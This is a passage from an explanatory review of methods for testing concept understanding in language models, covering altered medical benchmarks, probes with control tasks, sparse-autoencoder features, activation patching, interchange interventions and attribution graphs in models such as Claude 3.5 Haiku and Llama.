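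*None of the Others* (2025) proposes this as a general technique for multiple-choice benchmarks, and Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied it to medicine in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They started with 100 questions from MedQA, a standard test of medical knowledge. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, 68 remained after a clinical expert checked that "None of the other answers" was the only correct choice. The researchers asked six models, including two reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini), to reason step by step.

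Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that, after the change, DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These figures may instead be how many fewer questions each model answered correctly than before. PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* repeats the researchers' warning about a system that falls from 80 to 42 per cent, a drop of about 26 questions out of 68, which matches Llama's figure. On either reading, the change hurt Llama far more than DeepSeek.

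It is less clear what the drop measures. An ordinary medical exam asks for the best of the options, so a candidate can pick the right treatment without being sure that each of the others is wrong. To choose "None of the other answers", the candidate has to rule out every one. This can be hard to judge, since the expert found that nearly a third of the altered questions did not have a single clear answer. Models may also have learned that exam writers seldom make "none of the others" correct. A useful control would be to add the same option to questions that still contain the right treatment. This would show whether a model avoids the option out of habit. It would also detect a model that always chooses the option, which would score perfectly on the altered questions without knowing any medicine.

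Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, describe the opposite kind of test, in which the model should keep its answer. They add details to MedQA questions, such as irrelevant medical facts, after clinicians have confirmed that the changes are suitable. Using both kinds of test would be better than using either alone, because a model that always keeps its first answer would do well on this one but badly on one where the answer should change.

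Writing new questions addresses only the narrower worry that a model has memorised published answers. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, recent models got nearly everything right and did about as well on newly written questions as on published ones, which is evidence that they had not just memorised the answers. But different models also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, which could happen if they had learned the same associations from overlapping training data. Models could still use such associations to answer new questions.

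### Learning a new task in the same domain

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, change the task. They take a model that makes good predictions, give it a little training on a new task from the same domain, and look at how it generalises. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. A physicist who sees a few measurements of a planet will try rules that involve masses and distances. If a model has learned the law behind its original data, it should favour rules built from the quantities in that law.

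Their simplest example is a counter that moves along a line of five squares, starting on the first. They trained models to predict the next move from long sequences of moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both leave the counter on the second square, so a model that keeps track of the counter's position should treat the two sequences alike. The researchers randomly labelled each square 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled sequences, and had it label new ones. They did this 100 times with different labels.

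Let φ(x) be the square on which sequence x ends, and let m<sub>D</sub>(x) be the label the model gives x after training on the small dataset D. The researchers measured two probabilities:

- respecting the state: P(m<sub>D</sub>(x) = m<sub>D</sub>(x′)) when φ(x) = φ(x′)
- distinguishing the state: P(m<sub>D</sub>(x) ≠ m<sub>D</sub>(x′)) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Both measures are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A model that gives every input the label 0 respects the state perfectly but never distinguishes one square from another, so a tester again needs both measures.

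A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although the move it rated most likely was always legal. On the board game Othello, the models tended to group together different positions that allow the same next moves. This simplification is sensible for a model that only has to predict moves, but it loses information that other tasks need. The models had still learned something useful about the board. After training to decide which colour had more pieces, the transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had not.

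The best-known result is about whether a model that can predict the positions of planets, as Kepler could, has also found Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around suns until its predictions of their positions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r²,

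where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula each time, and none made physical sense. In one sample, the predicted force varied with cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't involve distance. To check that the search could find the correct law, the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

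But the control had an advantage. When a planet is far lighter than its sun, its orbit reveals very little about its own mass, so the force can't be calculated from the orbit alone. The researchers partly made up for this by including two force readings from each test system in the training data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass didn't matter, and the model still predicted them poorly. These checks make it unlikely that missing information about mass explains the failure.

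The result shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without learning a general law. But this model was small by today's standards, with 109 million parameters, and was trained only on orbits, so the result doesn't show that larger models trained on other material lack such a law.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small experiment on three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's position at 450 points in time, along with the force at ten of those points, and asked it for the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. But in the prompt they called the forces "outcomes" and never explained what they were, so a model that can apply Newton's law could have failed to identify that it was relevant. Repeating the experiment with the word "force" in the prompt would help to distinguish that failure from an inability to apply the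 law.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence (what they know of a language) from their performance (how they use it on a particular occasion). Performance also depends on memory, attention and time. A behavioural test measures only performance, so the tester has to judge whether a failure reflects missing competence or has another cause.

GPT-4 got 38.6 per cent of base-9 sums right without examples and 88.4 per cent after 16 worked examples. Perhaps it could already carry in any base and the examples prompted it to, or perhaps it learned the procedure from them. In base 11, a single worked example lowered its score from 56.5 to 25.7 per cent. A low score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do.

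Some failures have nothing to do with the concept. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro did not answer one Mystery Blocksworld problem because its safety filter blocked the response as possibly dangerous. Words such as "attack" and "pain" presumably triggered the filter. A tester who counted this as a failure to plan would be measuring the filter. Replacing such words with random strings avoids this problem but makes the text longer and harder to read. If the model then reaches its reasoning limit, as Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did, the tester should raise the limit where possible and see whether the failure remains.

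People might fail the same items. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people can adapt to new rules given enough time, even if they would do worse under time pressure, but they did not test this. Most people who can add would need several attempts at base 9, and few could plan with hundreds of blocks named by random strings. We wouldn't conclude that they don't understand addition or stacking. A fair comparison would give people enough time and paper, and the model enough reasoning tokens.

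A pass is also open to interpretation, because Mystery Blocksworld has been public for years and newer models may have trained on it or on similar puzzles. This may partly explain why o1-preview did better on it than on fresh random strings, although the researchers also changed the prompt format. New names and new tasks make simple recall less likely, but a model can still recognize the underlying puzzle, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows.

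These tests also cannot rule out a large enough collection of shortcuts. A model with a separate memorised procedure for each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16 could pass every version of the addition test that Wu and colleagues used, and then fail in base 13. A tester can make this less likely by choosing the base at random from a wide range. A model that converts the numbers to base 10, adds them and converts the answer back would still pass in any base, and it should, because the conversion uses what a base is. The tester needs to exclude methods that work only for the cases in the test, but a finite set of questions can only make such methods unlikely.

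## Is the concept represented inside the model, and is the representation used?

Besides asking questions, a tester with access to a model's activations can look for the concept inside the model. The tester has to find activity that varies with the concept, then test whether the model uses that activity when it answers.

### Reading a property with a probe

The usual tool for the first step is a probe. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, for example, a tester would:

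1. Run the model on thousands of sentences in which people have marked each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and record the activations for each word at one layer.
2. Train the probe to predict the part of speech from those activations, without changing the model.
3. Score the probe on new sentences.

A high probe score shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the part of speech. But the probe may have learned much of the link between words and their parts of speech during its own training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk". If the activations identify the word, the probe can memorise that "walk" is a verb, even if the model represents nothing about verbs.

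Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorising with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Walk" might always be an adverb, for instance, and "the" always a plural noun. The model can't have learned these tags from its training text, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is

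selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a probe gets 90 of 100 real tags right and 85 of 100 random ones. Its selectivity is only 5 points, and because it can memorise so well, its score on the real tags is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found real cases like this when they tested several probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using 45 tags.

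| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (weighted sums of the activations) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real tags. Only the control task shows that the second probe could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising. Cutting it down to ten hidden units made it much more selective, with almost no loss of accuracy.

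The control can also change which layer of a model looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe on both tasks.

Selectivity has problems of its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb but has only one tag in the control task, so the control, unlike the real task, rewards pure memorising. Using selectivity also means attributing the control score entirely to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.5 per cent of the random tags right. It therefore looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the researchers'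 other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity shows only that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that a model has a concept, not that the model lacks it.

A control is most useful if it reproduces the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states, copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning, would lead it to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded just by detecting how early a state came. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in their main analysis beat these controls, so they were detecting more than position.

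### Do better probe scores go with better behaviour?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models handle a concept better when a probe can read it more easily from their activations. The study compared 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using grammar as the concept.

One study trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical links between words, such as the link from a verb to its subject. It then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of sentences like "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

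None of the three probes reliably predicted which models would do better on BLiMP as a whole. The best one explained about 5 per cent of the variation between models, which could easily be chance. Across 13 areas of grammar, the only significant relationship was for pairs like "The girls hurt themselves" and "The girls hurt herself". But a control probe trained to recover how similar words are in meaning also predicted how well models handled irregular word forms, although the two should be unrelated. With so many comparisons, one correlation is weak evidence.

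They also looked at individual sentences. In some pairs, a model needs to connect the verb with the right subject, so we would expect it to choose correctly when the probe finds that connection and wrongly when it doesn't. In three of four difficult sets of sentences, the probe's result and the model's choice matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models, close to the 50 per cent expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

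A tester therefore shouldn't use a probe's score in place of a behavioural test, or to predict which of two models will do better. The models may still use grammatical structure in a form that these probes don't detect, or differ in how well they turn it into probabilities for sentences. A sample of 32 models could also be too small to reveal a modest relationship, and the researchers did not alter any internal states to test the effect.

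Probes can also score much higher than the models they are trained on. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), He, Nie and colleagues trained probes on Llama and Qwen models to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probes scored 97 per cent on syntax, but the models themselves scored only 56.1 per cent when asked which of two sentences was better. Every method gave lower scores for meaning, which the researchers tested with pairs such as "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture".

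He and colleagues treat the probe's score as a measure of the model's underlying competence. To allow for memorising, they also train the probe on random numbers in place of activations. If it scores *r* on those, they multiply its real score by 2(1 − *r*), so a probe that gets 0.6 on random numbers has its real score cut by a fifth. Even after this correction, the probe keeps its main advantage of having learned from thousands of labelled examples of the task.

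*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. To learn whether a model uses some information, a tester has to change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes.

### What counts as representing a concept?

Beckmann and Queloz combine several requirements for saying that a feature represents a concept. It should be sensitive, responding to the concept in any wording, language or medium. It should also be specific, not responding just as strongly to other things. It should help cause the model's behaviour towards the concept, in a way that explains why the model succeeds. They take these causal requirements from Yetman and Williams. Finally, it must be possible for the feature to be wrong, for instance by responding to a different bridge as if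 it were the Golden Gate.

Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

x ≈ b + f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub>d<sub>3</sub> + …

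Here x is the list of activations for one token, b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f measures how active its direction is. The researchers' largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They named each direction based on the texts that made it most active. The sums captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, so they leave out part of what the model computes.

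Templeton and colleagues tested the sensitivity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, with any English removed. In each language, the bridge feature was, on average, the most active feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, which is more surprising because the autoencoder was trained only on text. But the researchers could not say how often the feature fails to respond when it should, because they had no unbiased way to collect texts about the bridge.

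To test whether the feature was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand passages that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Passages that produced strong activity matched the bridge very well, while weaker activity also occurred with other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. A LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, argues that the feature's name gives a false sense of security because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activity matters most because it has the most effect on what the model does. Both points are reasonable, and a tester can account for both by stating how active a feature must be before its name applies.

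Forcing the feature up made the model describe itself as the bridge, which is evidence that the feature has a causal role in the model's output. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, where the feature is never close to the level the researchers set.

Another feature responded to mistakes in computer code. It became active at a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, and at other errors such as dividing by zero, but not at the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers artificially raised its activation, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they forced the activation far below zero on code with a real bug, the model gave the output that correct code would have produced.

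A third feature responded to the name of a function, such as "bar", if the program defined "bar" to add two numbers, but not if "bar" multiplied them. It also responded when "bar" called a second function that did the adding. The name was the same in each program, so the feature must have depended on what the function did rather than on its label. When the researchers artificially increased the feature's activation while the model was evaluating a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and wrote that the function returns the sum.

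### Separating a concept from the word for it

Researchers can also separate a concept from its word by moving internal states from one prompt to another. This is called activation patching, and it has three steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a target prompt, but at a chosen token and layer, replace the activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the model finish, and see how its answer has changed.

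In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) took Llama 2's activations from a source prompt and used them to replace those in a target prompt, one layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt. In one example, the source prompt asks the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese.

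| Layer at which they replaced the activations | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had happened |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle layers, the replacement changed the language of the answer but not the concept. The model apparently determined the language before the concept.

To change the concept but not the language, the researchers replaced the activations at the word being translated, in one layer and every later layer. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", although that wasn't the correct answer to either prompt.

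This result still has two explanations. The state they moved might stand for books in general, or it might stand for the German word "Buch", which the model then translates from German into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues separated these by averaging the states for "book" from prompts in five languages. Suppose each state is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. The average is then

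z<sub>book</sub> + (z<sub>German</sub> + z<sub>Dutch</sub> + z<sub>Chinese</sub> + z<sub>Spanish</sub> + z<sub>Russian</sub>)/5,

which keeps the concept intact. If the states instead belonged to particular words, averaging them should produce a muddle.

The average across languages made the right Chinese word more likely than a state from a single language did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such improvement, so the benefit doesn't come simply from smoothing out noise. Several other models behaved the same way. The models could also write a definition from an averaged state, and it was usually about as good as the one they wrote when given the word.

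The researchers tested simple concepts, mostly things one can draw. They did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A shared state for "book" and "Buch" also does not show that the model knows what books are for. That knowledge depends on how the concept connects to others.

A feature that appears in every language may also do very little. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that start translation in two of Google's Gemma models. In each model, they found 22 features that were regularly active in all four language combinations they tried. They then doubled each feature's activity, or set it to zero, and measured translation quality. If a feature starts translation, doubling its activity should improve quality and setting it to zero should reduce it.

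Only one feature in each model did this consistently. In Gemma 2, doubling that feature raised the quality score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. It had the same kind of effect in all 23 language combinations the researchers later tested. Most of the other 21 features had small or inconsistent effects, so a tester who checked only when the features were active would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

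A drop in performance after removing a feature isn't enough to show that the feature represents the concept. Removing one feature in Gemma 3 lowered the translation score by 10 to 20 points, but doubling the feature also made the translations worse. The model evidently needs this feature for something, but the feature doesn't simply turn translation on.

### Testing a hypothesis about the steps

Activation patching is most informative when the tester predicts the result beforehand. In an interchange intervention, the tester bases this prediction on a hypothesis about the steps the model takes. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at a particular location inside it, and then adds z.

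Suppose the base input is 1, 2 and 3. While the network processes it, we replace the activations at that place with those it produces there for a source input of 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the place now holds 4 + 5, and the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 15, so the network is unlikely to answer 12 unless it works in something like the way we supposed.

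The interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network answers as the hypothesis predicts. For *n* pairs of a base input b and a source input s,

interchange accuracy = (number of pairs for which N(b, s) = H(b, s)) / *n*,

where N(b, s) is the network's answer after the swap and H(b, s) is the predicted answer.

Two imaginary networks both add x and y perfectly. Network A stores x + y at the place we chose, while Network B stores only x there and brings in y by another route.

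| Base | Source | Predicted answer | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 12 | 4 + 2 + 3 = **9** |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0, 4, 7 | 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 | 0 + 2 + 1 = **3** |
| 3, 1, 4 | 5, 1, 2 | 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 | 10 | 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 |
| 6, 0, 2 | 1, 5, 8 | 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 | 8 | 1 + 0 + 2 = **3** |

Network A has an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent and network B has one of 25 per cent, although the two give the same answer to every ordinary sum. B matches the prediction in the third row only because y is 1 in both inputs. Over all pairs of inputs with numbers from 0 to 9, it would match a tenth of the time. A tester who used only pairs with the same y would score both networks at 100 per cent, so the swaps have to include cases in which rival hypotheses predict different answers.

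Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a network that behaves perfectly and fits the obvious hypothesis only partly. It takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true. The hypothesis is that one internal number stands for *a* and another for *b*. In fact, each contains a little of the other input:

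first number = 0.45*a* + 0.05*b*

second number = 0.05*a* + 0.5*b*

The network answers "true" if the two numbers add up to more than 1. When *a* and *b* are both true, the numbers add up to 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05, so it correctly answers "true". If we replace the first number with 0.45, its value when *a* is true and *b* is false, the total falls to exactly 1 and the network answers "false". The hypothesis predicts no change, because *a* is true in both inputs.

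The network matches the prediction in 26 of the 32 possible swaps, an interchange accuracy of 81.25 per cent. But a network that always answered "false" would score 75 per cent, because "false" is the predicted answer in 24 of the swaps. Interchange accuracy, like a probe's accuracy, needs to be compared with a baseline, especially when there are only two possible answers.

In a larger experiment, Geiger and colleagues used pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. One can work out how such sentences relate by comparing the smaller phrases first ("baker" and "angry baker") and then combining the results. A network based on BERT, a language model from 2018, classified 88 per cent of new pairs correctly, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed these steps. An older type of network classified 46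 per cent correctly and showed no sign of following them.

A tester could use this method on the story about the mouldy Pringles to check whether the model works out if Mary knows about the mould and uses this to predict what she will do. In the base story, she picks up the sealed can. In the source story, a shop assistant has warned her about the mould. The tester would take the internal state that seems to represent Mary's knowledge from the model's run on the source story and copy it into the run on the base story. If the model uses that state, its prediction should change from Mary paying for the chips to Mary reporting them. The copied state might also contain traces of the warning's wording, so the tester should repeat the swap with stories in which Mary finds out in other ways, such as seeing the mould through a clear bag.

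It is hard to know which activations to swap, because a concept may not have its own set of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) searches for directions in activation space that behave as the hypothesis predicts, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies this approach to the language model Alpaca. Such a search can find a concept spread over many neurons, but if it is too flexible, it can also find a match that is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

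### An early set of tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, combined several of these methods into a set of pass-or-fail tests. They based the tests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, which holds that concepts must apply to things in the world, combine to form other concepts, and act as causes and effects in the mind.

Researchers tested five image networks on simple pictures from 18 classes with invented names, such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combines a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy edge. A dax, for instance, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. For each network, they trained one linear classifier to name a picture's class and others to detect the separate parts, such as "oval".

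| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The system names pictures by the features that define each class | Passed, with about 98 per cent correct |
| Token of a type | A detector for "oval" also works on classes that were not in its training | Passed, though less well if each concept came from only one class |
| Modular | After the researchers remove layout, a detector can't find it but can still find shape and edge | Mostly passed |
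| Causal | After they remove layout, the system can no longer use it to name pictures | Failed by all five networks |

The first result was fairly robust. When 99 per cent of the training pictures in each class had the same colour, a network could have learned the colours and ignored the shapes. But networks pretrained on other images still named about 75 per cent of new pictures correctly when colour was no help, while guessing would get 5.6 per cent right.

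The causal failure is harder to interpret. To remove layout, the researchers deleted the direction that best separated the layouts. The detectors could then no longer tell the layouts apart, but the classifier that named the pictures still could, so some information about layout must have remained. Deleting more directions damaged all the concepts.

Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations. The networks might represent "dax" as a whole, in addition to "oval" and "horizontal", and the naming classifier might rely on that whole representation. Or their removal method might have been too crude, because it could delete only information that a linear classifier can read, and they applied it only to each network's final output. They note that newer methods might give a different result.

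The parts became readable in earlier layers than the whole, as we would expect if the networks build the whole from the parts. But if "dax" depends on "oval", a network that mistakes an oval for a rectangle should also mistake a dax for a blick, which differs from a dax only in shape. In most of the networks, mistakes about the parts did not coincide with mistakes about the whole until the final layer. This is inconclusive, because when two classifiers can't detect a difference, their outputs may be arbitrary and needn't agree. The experiments therefore leave open whether a network recognises a dax because it has recognised ovals in a row, or represents all three concepts without connecting them.

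## Are the concepts it depends on connected to it in the right way?

The dax experiments did not show whether a network that represents a concept and its parts also connects them. A tester can check whether one concept depends on another by tracing the connections between the features that represent them. The tester can also change something the concept depends on and see whether the model's other answers change to match.

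### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to one token of its answer. In most layers of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a set of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes the information at each token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, considered single neurons hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore replace the neurons with features, in five steps:

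1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP. The training penalises it for errors and also for using many features at once, so only about a hundred features are active on each token.
2. Run the prompt with these features in place of the neurons. Add a correction wherever the features miss part of the original output, and hold the attention as it was in the original model. The combination now gives exactly the original model's output for this prompt.
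3. Draw a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each correction and each likely next token. Draw an edge wherever one node contributes directly to a later one.
4. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer.
5. Go back to the original model, raise or lower some of the features, and check whether the effects match the graph.

The strength of an edge from feature s to feature t is

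contribution = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t).

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 3 to that feature's input. A negative contribution inhibits the later feature. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so the graph shows what made each feature active.

Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Hundreds of nodes may remain, so researchers group similar ones by hand. The graph also shows what information attention moved, but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later worked on this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

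An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model until an intervention in that model supports it, because the replacement might reach the same output in a different way. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

### From symptoms to a diagnosis

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024. In one prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about.

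The model's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but a model could give this answer without making the diagnosis. Medical texts often list headache, high blood pressure and visual disturbances together, so a model could simply associate the symptom words with the answer.

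The attribution graph showed a different route. Features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next. The preeclampsia features then activated features for visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were active at the same time.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became less active, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the rival disorders. If the model had produced its answer directly from the symptom words, suppressing the diagnosis should have made little difference. We would expect a vague or irrelevant answer if the suppression had only damaged the model, rather than a symptom that fits the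 other diagnosis it had represented.

In this graph, the question depends on the diagnosis, and the diagnosis depends on the symptoms. The suppression tests only the first dependency. To test the second, one could suppress the pregnancy features and see whether the preeclampsia features weaken.

The researchers' "preeclampsia" group is also rather broad. Some of its features respond most strongly to the word itself, some to discussions of its symptoms, and some to any passage about the condition. The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on this group, but not that the model knows why preeclampsia affects eyesight. Showing that would require a deeper test, perhaps with questions about what the condition does to blood vessels.

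Lindsey and colleagues present the case as a proof of concept with textbook symptoms. Another of their cases was less clear. For a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But the graph did not show whether the model had compared how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis, and the features for the artery problem received little input from the symptoms in the prompt.

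### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

A model can also use a sound route and a shortcut at once. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". One route in the graph went from Dallas to Texas, then combined Texas with "capital" to reach Austin. The other went directly from Dallas to Austin, a link that is easy to learn because texts that mention Dallas often mention Austin too.

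Both routes give the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which one the model used. The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so a model that used only the shortcut should have still answered "Austin".

Suppressing other features also had the expected effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals, but it hardly changed the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features left the "Texas" features about the same. In the graph, the answer depends on the state and the state depends on the city, and these experiments tested both dependencies.

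Swapping a concept is more informative than removing it when a model has several routes to an answer. Queloz and Beckmann point out that several combinations of mechanisms may each be enough for a task, so that none is necessary. If a tester removed Texas and the model still answered "Austin", the model might have switched to the shortcut, so the result wouldn't show that it normally ignores Texas.

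The swap shows that the route through Texas can control the answer, at least when the researchers set the new features strongly enough. It doesn't show how much each route normally contributes. To find out which route determines the answer, a tester could choose a case where the two lead to different answers. For example, the larger Kansas City is in Missouri, so the capital of its state is Jefferson City, but a shortcut from the word "Kansas" would lead to Topeka.

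### One mechanism under several labels

A model that uses the same internal mechanism for tasks with different vocabularies is probably not handling each vocabulary by rote. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found such a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from 2024. They studied questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary addition.

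To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, gets 14, and converts that to February. Earlier work had found that the model represents the months in a circle, like the numbers on a clock, but it does not find the answer by moving six places around that circle.

The researchers established this with interchange interventions, copying the model's internal state from one question into another. When they copied the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the predicted month about as often as it answers ordinary questions about months correctly. For weekdays and hours, the copied sum produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. When they instead copied the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Across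 all swaps from months into addition, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and it never named a month.

The addition happens mostly in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that MLP reduced it only to 86 per cent. With one minor exception, the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours all belong to this group. Each helps track the sum in steps of a certain size, such as 2, 5 or 10. Switching off just the two neurons that distinguish odd sums from even ones made the model more likely to give a neighbouring month.

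If a model had memorised "six months after August is February" as a phrase, there would be no reason for that phrase to be stored with the mechanism for 6 + 8. The model would also need a separate answer for each combination of starting point and step. Even for steps of no more than one full cycle, there are 144 combinations for months, 49 for weekdays and 576 for hours. One way of adding, with a numbering for each list, covers them all. Beckmann and Queloz associate this kind of compact mechanism with principled understanding.

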